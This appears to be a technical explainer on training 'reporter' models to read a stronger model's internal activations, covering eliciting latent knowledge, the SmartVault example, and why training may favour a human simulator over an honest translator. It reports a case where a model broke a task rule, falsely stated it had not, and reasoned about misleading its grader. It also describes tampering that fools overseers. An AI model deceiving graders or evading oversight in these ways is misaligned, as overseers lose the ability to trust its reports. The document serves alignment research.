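# Incentives for a Trained Reporter to Use Another Model's Internal States

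## A reporter, a stronger model and access to its internal states

In AI safety research, a *reporter* is a model that developers train to answer questions about another model or to judge what that model produces. The other model is usually more capable. Papers call it the predictor, the agent or the target model, and this section calls it the *strong model*. Developers want reporters because an *overseer*, the person or model that judges the strong model's outputs and often rewards or approves them, cannot check everything that went into those outputs. Developers can help by giving the reporter access to the strong model's internal states, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. The reporter may still not use this access, or may use it for the wrong purpose.

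A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, called vectors, computes new ones and passes them on. These intermediate vectors are the network's *activations*, or internal states. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer computes one vector per token. That vector holds more than the identity of the token. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, they found signs that the model already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". When they altered the vector at that position to replace the rabbit with a mouse, the ending changed in roughly half of their attempts. The vector therefore encoded the plan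 before any of it appeared in the text, and the plan affected what the model wrote. But a person can't read the plan by looking at the vector, because it is a long list of unlabelled numbers.

### How a reporter receives the states

The most direct arrangement is to make the reporter part of the strong model. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that first infers what is happening in a scene, then uses a final stage, or "head", to turn the result into a prediction. The reporter is a second head that uses the same intermediate result to answer questions.

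Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, built something close to this for language models. Their reporter is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can switch on and off. The strong model answers a user with the adapter off. They then switch it on and insert a request for an honest review, and the same network judges what it has just written. Which states the reporter reads depends on how much of the conversation the adapter is applied to. If it is applied to the whole conversation, the network recomputes the earlier states with slightly different weights, so the reporter reads near-copies of what the strong model computed. This version had 96% overall accuracy at spotting misbehaviour that a model had learned to conceal, compared with 85 to 87% for versions trained to read the original states. Dietz and colleagues suggest that an adapter applied throughout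 may learn to amplify signs of misbehaviour in the earlier text. They trained each version only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A reporter can also be a separate language model that takes in the vectors much as it takes in words. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, fine-tuned a model to answer open-ended questions about activations in this way, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the range of training questions. The procedure of Karvonen and colleagues starts with the strong model reading some text, say a film review, while they save the vectors from one of its layers. They then write a prompt for the reporter that contains one placeholder per saved vector, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the reporter's own computation, they add each saved vector $v_i$ to the reporter's vector $h_i$ at the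 matching placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The formula keeps the direction of the strong model's vector but rescales it to the length of the reporter's own vector, so that vectors from different layers all have a size the reporter can handle. The reporter's prompt does not contain the review itself.

A tool can also translate the internal states into text for the reporter. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares three such tools. One is the logit lens, which converts an activation into a list of single tokens (30 in that comparison). Another is the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which writes a short description of what the activation contains. Any monitor that can read text can use the output of either.

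Such readings can be useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to name hidden attributes of a document, such as the native language of a person writing an essay in English. The researchers phrased each question in 32 ways, and for almost every phrasing the model did better with descriptions of a handful of its own activations than with the document itself. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor looked for a motivation that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with the readings and in under 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. But the reporter also inherits the tool's mistakes. The descriptions sometimes mention details that are not in the text, and a false claim about the model's reasoning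 is much harder to catch than one about its input.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond, to explain why anyone would want this access. The building has more sensors and actuators than a person could operate, so an AI runs them. The core of this AI is a predictor, the strong model in this example. It takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and a search procedure picks actions that lead to such videos.

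A sequence of actions can end with a video of the diamond on its pedestal either because the diamond is there or because someone has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. The people watching cannot tell these cases apart, and the actions are too complicated for them to follow. The predictor has to treat the cases differently, because it could hardly forecast what a tampered camera will show without taking the tampering into account. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, and they consider only blatant cases, in which the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but answers that the event never happened, on a matter as concrete as whether a diamond is in a room.

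Adding cameras may work for a while, but the owners would then be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system, and a sufficiently capable planner may find a way round those too. People can also have the relevant data and be unable to interpret it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging measurements to a human. Both receive the same numbers, but only the drone's model can infer the shape and distance of objects from the laser points. Friedl and colleagues call a variable *latent* for anyone who does not observe it directly. The difficulty comes from variables that are latent for the person asking the questions, because that person cannot check answers about them.

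In a milder case involving a real model, Anthropic's auditors found a training transcript, before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the task forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable to its script stating that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, readings of the model's activations described reasoning about a grader and how to mislead it, none of which appeared in the model's written output. A careful person could have found the macro in the script, but the motive for the false statement appeared only in the activation readings, which sometimes contain fabricated details.

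The same wish arises when one agent has to score another's actions. *Informed oversight*, a short article on that problem, considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as the action, so that the overseer can use all the information the agent had. The drawback is that the overseer must then understand something about how that particular agent thinks.

### Two reporters that agree on every easy question

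Suppose the SmartVault's developers add a reporter head and train it to answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" They need training answers they can trust, so they use scenes that a human can fully understand from the video and the actions, such as uneventful days, open thefts and clumsy attempts to tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that would do well on this training.

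To make the difference exact, they assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The two nets may contain different variables. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while the human might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

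The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a human who saw them would conclude. Four scenes show where their answers differ.

| Scene | Direct translator: is the diamond in the room? | Human simulator: is the diamond in the room? | Can humans label it reliably? |
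|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries the diamond off in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A robber covers the lens with a crude photograph, then visibly leaves with the diamond | No | No | Yes |
| A robber alters the camera feed undetectably and takes the diamond | No | Yes | No |

In the first three scenes both reporters answer correctly, so any loss that depends only on their answers is the same for both. The fourth scene is the one the owners care about, but they cannot put it in the training set because nobody watching could label it correctly. Equal loss does not determine which of the two reporters training would produce.

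The direct translator can still be wrong. If a thief fools both the predictor and the human, the translator passes on the predictor's mistake. Friedl and colleagues therefore distinguish honesty, which is accurate reporting of what the model believes, from truthfulness, and show that one can occur without the other.

The human labels in this example are one of three training signals that recur in work on reporters. In *imitation training*, developers supply the answers and the reporter learns to reproduce them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), for instance, uses explanations generated by an outside procedure. With *reward*, the reporter writes its own answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With *reconstruction*, a second model tries to rebuild the original activation from the reporter's words alone, and a closer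 match counts as a better description.

### What a reporter can do with the states

A reporter with access to the stronger model's internal states may ignore them and answer from the question, whatever text it has, and what it learned in its own earlier training. For example, a SmartVault reporter might say "yes" every time it is asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, because diamonds in vaults usually stay there.

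The reporter may also read the states only to recover other information, which it then uses to answer. In *text inversion*, it recovers the strong model's input text from the activations and answers from that text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to methods that describe activations in natural language. Similarly, the human simulator gets the predicted video from the predictor and then predicts what a person would conclude from it. Both reporters would answer worse without the states, so evidence that a reporter uses its access is not enough to show that it reports what the strong model represents.

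The remaining possibility, which developers hope for, is that the reporter reports what the strong model represents. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a text about a woman called Alice and a question about her country of origin, which the text does not give. If the strong model knows the country, its activations may contain it, and a reporter can read it from them. But a reporter might instead recover only the text about Alice and fill in the country from its own knowledge. When the reporter and the strong model know the same facts, both methods give the same answer, but only the first reveals anything about the strong model. The first method finds *privileged information*, which is available from the strong model's internal states but not from its input text.

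The ambiguity is worse when the question is about the strong model's own reasoning. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a model that is about to abandon a line of argument just after its text has mentioned modular arithmetic. A reporter describes the model as uncertain about modular arithmetic. That sentence is the same whether the reporter detected the uncertainty or recovered two nearby words and added a plausible guess.

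## When reading the internal states lowers the training loss

Training changes a reporter's weights to lower its *loss*. When the reporter learns to reproduce supplied answers, the loss on a question is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the supplied answer, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The loss is about 0.01 nats if that probability was 99%, and about 4.6 nats if it was 1%. Training therefore pushes the reporter to read the other model's activations only if reading them makes the supplied answers easier to predict, even if the activations contain exactly what the developers want to know.

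### Activations can help without adding information

Call the text and question that the reporter sees $X$, the strong model's activations $H$ and the supplied answer $Y$. Suppose that the reporter sees everything the strong model saw, and that the strong model's weights stay fixed. The same text then always produces the same activations. In Shannon's information theory, which measures how much one variable reduces the uncertainty about another, such activations add nothing to the text:

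$$I(Y;H\mid X)=0$$

The text $X$ determines $H$, so someone who already has the text learns nothing more about $Y$ from $H$. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved a version of this for BERT, an early language model. Its activations cannot provide more information about a property such as a word's part of speech than the sentence itself does. They took this as a reason to doubt *probing*, which means training a classifier to predict some property from activations.

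Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) concluded instead, in *Conditional probing*, that mutual information is the wrong thing for a probe to estimate. An encrypted document carries as much Shannon information about its topic as the decrypted version, because the measure allows for unlimited work, including breaking the code, but any real reader would prefer the decrypted version.

They built on a measure from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It starts from a set $\mathcal V$ of prediction rules that a reader is able to use, for example every setting of the weights in a reporter of a given size. The best loss that such a reader can reach is

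$$L_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ assigns to the answer $Y$ after seeing $X$, and "inf" means the lowest average loss that any rule in the set can reach or approach. The *usable information* in $X$ about $Y$ is the best loss without $X$ minus the best loss with it. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon information. With a smaller set, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

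For a reporter that already has the text, the relevant quantity is the conditional version that Hewitt and colleagues introduced:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H\to Y\mid X)=L_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)-L_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,H)$$

The most that reading the activations can lower the reporter's loss is its best loss with the text alone minus its best loss with both the text and the activations. Hewitt and colleagues used this difference for small classifiers. This report derives the application to reporters from their definition.

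It matters that the text appears in both terms, because a reporter that already has the text gains nothing from activations that only repeat it. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained linear classifiers to predict parts of speech from RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers. Given only one layer's activations, the classifier had a loss of 0.117 bits at layer 4, 0.126 at layer 7 and 0.161 at layer 12, so later layers appeared to hold less information about parts of speech. When the classifier also received the vector for the word itself, the loss was 0.109 bits at both layer 4 and layer 7, so the information lost between those layers was only what the word already supplied.

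Under this accounting, looking up a memorised fact also counts as computation. In the earlier example, the text does not state Alice's country of origin, but the country is still a function of the text because an unrestricted set of rules includes one that maps "Alice" to the right country. So when $H$ is a fixed function of $X$, the computation a reporter avoids by reading the activations includes looking up facts it never learned.

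The benefit cannot be negative if the reporter can ignore the activations, a condition Xu and colleagues call *optional ignorance*. Many trainable networks meet this condition because they can set the relevant weights to zero, but a method that overwrites part of the reader's computation may not meet it. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) substituted one model's activation at the last token of its prompt for a second model's activation, without training either model on the task. When a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters passed its activation to one with 9 billion, the larger model's accuracy at writing factual biographies fell from 94.6% to 88.1%, though its score on school mathematics problems rose from 80% to 90%. A trained reader that could discard the activation could have avoided the drop in biography accuracy.

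### Where a benefit can come from

In the simplest case, the internal states help because the strong model saw text that the reporter did not. In one of Ramesh and Li's tests, a model read a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and a second copy of the same model had to name the country Alice was in without seeing the sentence. With Llama 3.1 8B, the second copy was right 2% of the time on its own and 83% when it received a single activation from the first. A single model that saw both the sentence and the question scored 86%.

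Withholding text therefore gives a reporter a strong incentive to read the activations, but also to use text inversion, because recovering the missing sentence would be enough to answer. For a reader with unlimited ability, activations computed from the missing text can never be more useful than the text itself.

Activations can also depend on things that are not in any text the reporter sees. A language model chooses each token by a random draw, so two runs from the same prompt may reach different answers. If a reporter has to predict the final answer from the prompt alone, activations from the end of the reasoning help because they reflect the tokens that were drawn. This advantage disappears when the reporter sees the whole transcript, which already contains those tokens. Activations also depend on the strong model's weights. When developers train one reporter on several models, such as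 copies with different hidden motives, the same text can produce different activations in different models, and these differences help the reporter identify the model.

Randomness is useful to the reporter only if the supplied answers depend on it. In a detailed version of the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues let the predictor draw a random sample of its internal variables and give that sample to the reporter. The human who judges the answers sees only the video and the actions, so the randomness in the sample gives the reporter no information about the human's judgement beyond what the video and the actions provide.

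A reporter may also see all of the text and be unable to work out the answer from it, but could do so with the activations. Developers hope for this situation when the strong model is more capable than the reporter. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the direct translator might have an advantage here because it can reuse the predictor's work in figuring out what is happening in the scene. They considered penalising computation for this reason.

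The reporter must also be able to decode the activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold much Shannon information about an answer but little usable information if it encodes the answer in a highly nonlinear form. When the activations are a fixed function of the text, the benefit of reading them therefore disappears for a very weak reporter, which cannot decode them, and for an unlimited one, which does not need them. Xu and colleagues proved that enlarging the set of available rules never raises the best loss, so neither term of the conditional measure can rise as the reporter grows, but the difference between them can rise or fall.

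To an observer with limited computing power, an answer that is too hard to compute looks much like a random one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which presents a theory of what such observers can learn from data, classes the output of a pseudorandom number generator as unpredictable, even though a program determines every digit. If the strong model's activations contained the generator's next number, reading them would help a reporter as much as if the number were truly random.

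Ramesh and Li tested pairs of models that both saw the same question. They used different models because identical ones would produce identical activations, which would communicate nothing. When Llama 3.2 3B received an activation from the larger Llama 3.1 8B, its score on biographies rose from 79.4% to 81.5%, still below the larger model's own 83.9%. On mathematics it rose from 58% to 61%, well within the margin of error of about 5 points. These small gains do not show how much a trained reporter could extract, because the smaller model had not been trained to read the activation. Even a trained reader may gain nothing from access when it can already answer the question from the text. Across six sets of factual questions, Li and colleagues found that a Llama model with only the text matched the average accuracy of a trained activation reader.

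### Ten thousand questions

How much a reporter can lower its training loss by reading the other model's activations depends on how often the text suggests the wrong answer. This example has 10,000 yes/no questions, half with the true answer "yes". The *appearance* is the answer that the text suggests for each question. It is wrong on 1% of them, 50 whose true answer is "yes" and 50 whose true answer is "no". The example assumes that the reporter can always work out the appearance, that nothing in the text shows which 100 questions are misleading, and that the activations reveal the truth. The figures that follow are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in an experiment.

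Suppose first that the developers supply true answers. The best strategy without the activations is to give the appearance a probability of 99% every time. The average loss is then

$$-0.99\ln 0.99-0.01\ln 0.01\approx 0.056\ \text{nats}$$

A reporter that reads the truth perfectly has zero loss, so reading the activations lowers the loss by at most 0.056 nats per question, or about 808 bits over the whole set. More than 80% of this reduction comes from the 100 misleading questions, where the text-only reporter has a loss of 4.6 nats each. The reduction is smaller if the activations reveal the truth imperfectly or if the text contains hints about which questions are misleading.

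Reading also has a drawback, because training has to find a procedure that extracts the truth from the activations. One way to weigh this drawback against the benefit is to add the bits needed to specify a reporter to the bits needed to record the labels with its help, and to prefer the reporter with the smaller total. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a probing method that uses this kind of count. Suppose the procedure for reading the truth adds 300 bits to the specification of the text-only reporter. The table compares a reporter that reads and reports the truth with one that reports the appearance.

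| Supplied answers | Misleading questions | Extra bits for the labels | Extra bits including the 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1% | −808 | −508 |
| True | 0.1% | −114 | +186 |
| Copies of the appearance | 1% | +808 | +1,108 |
| Copies of the appearance | 0.1% | +114 | +414 |

With true answers, reading the internal states lowers the training loss overall when 100 questions are misleading but not when only 10 are. The threshold is about 31. More data would also help. If 0.1% of questions are misleading, the developers need roughly 26,300 questions before reading lowers the loss overall. Gradient descent, the usual training method, does not literally count bits, so the 300 bits stand for whatever makes a way of reading hard to learn.

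If the supplied answers copy the appearance, using the activations to report the truth raises the training loss. The text-only reporter can match every label with complete certainty, so its loss is zero. A reporter that reports the truth contradicts the label on 1% of questions and has a loss of 0.056 nats per question, even if it claims only 99% confidence. The conditional usable information is zero in this case, and it can never be negative, because the best available reporter ignores the activations when they don't lower the loss.

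### Why the push towards the activations fades

These totals compare finished reporters, but training proceeds in small steps, and each step depends on the errors that the reporter still makes. Suppose that a reporter adds two scores, one from the text and one from the activations. The activation score is $w\,g(h)$, where $g(h)$ is $+1$ if the activations indicate "yes" and $-1$ if they indicate "no", and $w$ is a weight that starts at zero. The reporter turns the total score into a probability $p$ of "yes" through the usual logistic function. With $y=1$ for a "yes" label and $y=0$ for a "no", the gradient of the loss is

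$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w}=(p-y)\,g(h)$$

The factor $p-y$ is the reporter's current error. Once the reporter can use the text to get $p$ close to $y$, the gradient is close to zero, however informative the activations are.

For the 10,000 questions, 1% of which are misleading, $p$ is 0.5 before the reporter has learned anything, and true labels push $w$ upwards with a total force of 5,000. If the reporter then learns to answer according to the appearance with 99% confidence, the force falls to 198, of which 99 comes from the 9,900 ordinary questions and 99 from the 100 misleading ones. With labels that copy the appearance, the force at the same point is 98, and it falls to about 1 as confidence rises to 99.99%.

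True labels therefore give a text-only reporter a small incentive to start using the activations, which lasts as long as it keeps getting the misleading questions wrong. But the reporter can also fix those errors by memorising which questions are misleading. Listing 100 out of 10,000 questions takes about 800 bits, and a network with millions of weights can easily store that many.

Experiments on other networks show the same effect. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a small network trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When a slight shift opened a narrow gap between them, so that a straight line could separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not change this, but a penalty on large output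 scores did, because it suppressed the response to the horizontal coordinate and so allowed the network to learn the vertical one.

The same paper also proves that, in a simplified, linearised network with two interacting features, making the stronger feature stronger reduces how much the trained network responds to the weaker one. The theorem does not cover language models that read activations. Still, a reporter usually starts as a language model that handles text well and has never seen another model's activations, so it is likely to learn to use the text first.

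### Whose answers the reporter copies

The source of the labels determines whether the text can account for them. In the table below, the reporter sees the same text as the strong model but is less capable. The entries follow from the conditional measure above, and no experiment has directly compared all four sources of labels.

| Source of the supplied answers | What determines an answer | Does a weaker reporter have reason to read the activations? |
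|---|---|---|
| A human weaker than the strong model | What the human saw and how the human reasons | Only if it cannot predict the human from the text |
| A human who inspected the activations with a tool | The text and what the tool revealed | Yes, where the tool changed answers in ways the text does not predict |
| The strong model itself | The strong model's computation and any random draws | Yes, where it cannot reproduce the answer from the text |
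| An interpretability procedure | The activations, and sometimes the effect of altering them | Usually, unless the text gives the result away |

A reporter has the least reason to read another model's internal states when its training labels are an unassisted human's answers. Christiano and colleagues observe that the human simulator is in some sense the correct way to produce such labels, since a human looking at the video produced them. A reporter that is too weak to model the human may still benefit from the activations, because a strong model that has learned from human writing may represent what people would conclude. The reporter would then be using the activations to predict the human's answers.

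Christiano and colleagues also consider taking the labels from a person who operates the SmartVault and tries to fool observers. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong. It could do better by reading what the predictor inferred. But a capable reporter could instead check all 100 flaws itself, using only human concepts, and never translate the predictor's knowledge. A weaker reporter may not have enough compute for that search, and would then have more reason to read the predictor's internal states.

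A human who inspects the activations can put information into the labels that the reporter could not have worked out from the text. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 questions were misleading. If the tool lets the human correct half of those 100, in no predictable pattern, the labels differ from the apparent answers on 50 questions, and a text-only reporter needs about 454 bits to record which ones. A reporter that reads the activations can pick out the 100 misleading questions but still has to guess which ones the human corrected, which takes 100 bits. Reading therefore saves about 354 bits, slightly more than the 300 it is assumed to require. The reporter with the lowest loss learns how often the assisted human notices a problem, so it gives each answer a probability of 50% on the 100 misleading questions, even though the activations reveal the truth.

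The benefit shrinks if the developers also show the reporter what the tool revealed, since those findings are then part of its text. The benefit also depends on the kind of help the human gets. Christiano and colleagues discuss AI assistants that improve the human's general understanding of the world without showing the human any activations. This help makes the labels more accurate, but a reporter that can follow the improved reasoning can still reproduce them without the activations.

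When the labels are the strong model's own answers, a reporter can lower its loss by reading the strong model's activations. The vector at the last layer fixes the probabilities of the next token, so a reporter that can decode it can predict the start of the answer without understanding anything that came before. If the strong model samples its answer, activations from before the sampling reveal only those probabilities. A copy of the strong model could compute them from the same text without access to the original's activations. Training on these labels also rewards the reporter for repeating the strong model's false answers. If the strong model represents that the diamond is gone but tells the user that it is safe, the reporter lowers its loss by answering "safe".

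*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses labels that an interpretability procedure computes from activations. To match such labels from the text alone, a reporter would generally have to imitate both the strong model and the procedure, which a weaker reporter often cannot do. Some labels are much easier to guess. If the procedure describes a vector as "French" whenever the strong model is reading French, a reporter that sees the text doesn't need the vector. If the procedure instead measures how much the strong model's output changes when the vector is deleted, the reporter is much less likely to be able to infer the result from the text. Reading the activations can then lower the reporter's training loss, and the reporter will learn to reproduce the procedure's mistakes along with its correct results.

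## What a reporter learns from copied human answers

A reporter can depend heavily on the strong model's internal states and still only predict what a human would answer. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021) illustrates this with two short programs. Both build a model of the world from the input and deduce a long list of statements from it, and both fail without that list. The honest program translates the question into the terms of those statements, looks up the result and translates it back into words. The other program treats the question as a string of characters and searches the list for a statement of the form "the human answers A to question Q".

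Hubinger was working on an idea of Paul Christiano's. In 2021, Christiano called the honest program the intended model. He called the other one the instrumental model because it gives good answers only as a means to a low training loss. In the SmartVault example, the intended model corresponds to the direct translator and the instrumental model to the human simulator.

### Why predicting the human may be easier to learn

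A model that predicts a world with people in it already has to predict what people say. To answer as a human would, a reporter only needs to find the model's prediction of what the labeller will write down. A direct translator needs rules that connect the model's own concepts to the words of a human language, and those rules contain a lot of detail that can't be compressed.

Human errors add to the human simulator's advantage. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, an honest reporter needed 808 extra bits because 1% of the labels copied a misleading appearance. That number grows with the dataset, while the translation rules take a fixed number of bits. If developers keep collecting labels with predictable errors, training eventually favors the human simulator, even if it began with a strong preference for honesty.

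Later in 2021 Christiano described a case in which the network does not need to predict people for any other purpose. Suppose the network describes the world in terms very different from a human's. It could learn a direct correspondence between its terms and the human ones, but that correspondence may be long. Or it could work out what video its internal states would produce, and then infer what a human watching that video would think was happening. This second procedure may be simpler because it only requires a model of how humans interpret what they see. It uses the internal states, but it loses everything the camera does not show.

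### Counting the bits

Christiano illustrated the argument with hypothetical numbers. The world model takes $N$ bits to specify, where $N$ is about a trillion. The instructions for finding the human's answer in it take 1,000 bits, and the translation rules take 10,000. If training favours shorter descriptions, it favours the human simulator, whose description is 9,000 bits shorter.

True answers to questions that humans get wrong could close this gap. If 1% of questions are misleading, as in the earlier example, closing it would take about 111,000 questions. The developers would have to label all of them correctly, including more than 1,100 that a human would normally get wrong.

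Christiano proposed a different way to remove the gap. The network has two output heads, one that translates and one that predicts the human's answer, and it is trained as if its contents had been drawn at random in two stages. The first stage draws both heads and half of the world model, but none of the facts about how humans answer questions. The second stage draws the rest repeatedly until the two heads agree on a set of trusted questions.

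The agreement condition saves bits because it rules out almost every way of filling in the human. A randomly chosen human model would use words in a random way, and its answers would almost never match those of the translation head. If only a fraction $2^{-10{,}000}$ of human models match, then knowing that the heads agree shortens the description by 10,000 bits:

$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2}+11{,}000\right)+\left(\tfrac{N}{2}-10{,}000\right)=N+1{,}000$$

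| What the network contains | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator only | 1,000 | 0 | $N$ + 1,000 |
| Direct translator only | 10,000 | 0 | $N$ + 10,000 |
| Both heads, no agreement condition | 11,000 | 0 | $N$ + 11,000 |
| Both heads, with the agreement condition | 11,000 | 10,000 | $N$ + 1,000 |

The honest head now adds no net complexity, because knowing how language works also narrows down how humans behave. But this only produces a tie, and Christiano doubted that the saving could ever exceed the complexity of the translation head, since the network could always satisfy the condition by making one head a copy of the other.

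To break the tie, Christiano added a second, more careful way of labelling. In the simple process, a person in the scene answers the question. In the complex process, labellers also consult recordings, other witnesses and AI assistants, so they catch some of that person's mistakes. The two heads have to agree only on a small dataset where the simple process is right. The head that gives the answers must also fit a larger dataset that includes cases where the simple process is wrong, so it cannot just predict the simple process. It could still predict the complex process. If predicting the complex process takes 2,000 bits, a network that does so with both heads takes $N$ + 2,000 bits. A network that pairs the translator with a head that predicts the simple process takes $N$ + 1,000 bits, so the honest option takes 1,000 fewer.

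That margin rests on several assumptions. The trusted questions must be varied enough to determine what counts as correct use of language, and their labels must be right. Random human models must be no more likely to use language correctly than random translation heads are. Agreement between the two labelling processes must not be rare enough to save more than 1,000 bits. If it were, the network could predict the complex process with one head and the simple process with the other, and training would favor this dishonest pair. Finally, a practical training method would have to estimate how rare agreement is. Christiano hoped to do this by alternating updates between the two groups of weights. He did not expect many of the details to hold up.

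### Problems with the two heads

Hubinger first considered whether the proposal is needed. A world model that includes humans must already contain much of the information about language that a translator needs, and Hubinger thought it very plausible that the translator could reuse it. But reuse would be difficult if the network modelled people as collections of neurons. If it instead modelled how people turn beliefs into words, including their biases, the simplest translator would copy those biases.

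The proposal's agreement condition has a weakness. Requiring two heads to agree is equivalent to giving the network one output and one check that must be true on every trusted question. The network can use that check for something other than comparing a translation with a human's answer. A human simulator could, for instance, use it to require that the world model be logically consistent, and save bits that way. The honest network can add the same requirement to its own check, but the savings from consistency and from agreement may overlap. If consistency already determines part of how the simulated humans use language, agreement between the heads no longer saves the full 10,000 bits.

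A more damaging version uses the check to require the world model to predict one part of each training input from another, such as the end of a video from its beginning. Few world models can do this for a whole dataset, and those that can will probably also get human language right. The human simulator then receives almost the entire saving, which leaves little to offset the translation rules. Hubinger thought this was probably fatal to the original proposal.

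The repair applied the check to all possible inputs instead of the training data. Since humans do not answer every conceivable question correctly, the heads then have to agree only where the human would understand the question. This creates a loophole that Hubinger called "rocks for brains". If the second stage fills in a human who understands nothing, the heads never have to agree, and the saving disappears. Testing whether the human *should* understand would avoid this, but specifying the test takes additional bits. The network could also fill in a human who never lets complicated situations arise. For example, predicting what people would say after living for a million years is hard, so the network saves bits by modelling people who never choose to live that long.

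Hubinger saw some possible solutions, such as requiring agreement only on a set of basic facts that developers could specify without a model of a human. A commenter on the post pointed out that open-ended questions are a further difficulty, because there are many true things to say about, for example, how to design a chair, and a reporter may have to predict the human to give the same ones. Christiano replied that training could instead penalise only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative.

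Bit counts like these make it doubtful that a condition on the reporter's answers can favour the translator, because a human simulator can usually exploit the same condition. However, they do not predict which reporter gradient descent would produce.

### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues instead tried to improve the labels until a reporter could no longer match them by predicting what a human would say. They began with the operator who plans the tampering in secret and then labels the result. A capable reporter can match these labels by checking for every software flaw that a human could think of. It makes mistakes in training only when the predictor missed the tampering, and the direct translator is wrong in those cases too, so training on these labels does not favour honesty. The two reporters differ only after training, for instance if the SmartVault corrupts a computer's memory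 by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows.

AI assistants could teach the operator new concepts. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and competent. Their counterexample is that the predictor learned by gradient descent, which may acquire some knowledge with far fewer resources than the assistants would need, because they have to advance by steps that people can follow. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. They want a method that takes only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone, and within that limit human understanding may never catch up. A reporter could then fit every label by reasoning with the best concepts that assisted humans had reached. Because these labels would contain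 more that is hard to work out, the reporter would have more incentive to read the predictor's states than it would if humans had no assistants, but it would still have no incentive to report anything beyond what the assisted humans understood.

To close this gap, humans could adopt the best available model of the world even if science would never have led them to it. A speculative method called *imitative generalisation* searches for the change to the humans' beliefs that most improves their predictions. If the search is as efficient as gradient descent, the humans should end up knowing as much as the predictor. But the model that predicts best may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video very well and still be unable to label whether the diamond is there. The labels would then reward knowledge of what the camera will show, which the human simulator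 also has.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the computer code that runs our universe. People might need only a few years to find familiar objects in the code, and the right correspondence might be obvious once they had found it. But to write a training loss, developers have to state what makes a correspondence right. If they can't, they still have to choose between a translator and a human simulator.

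### The hope that honesty comes naturally

These counterexamples do not show that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues themselves found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would still translate honestly on hard ones. The predictor already understands the scene, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that understanding into words. In 2021 Christiano had the impression that many machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected sufficiently capable models to generalise this way.

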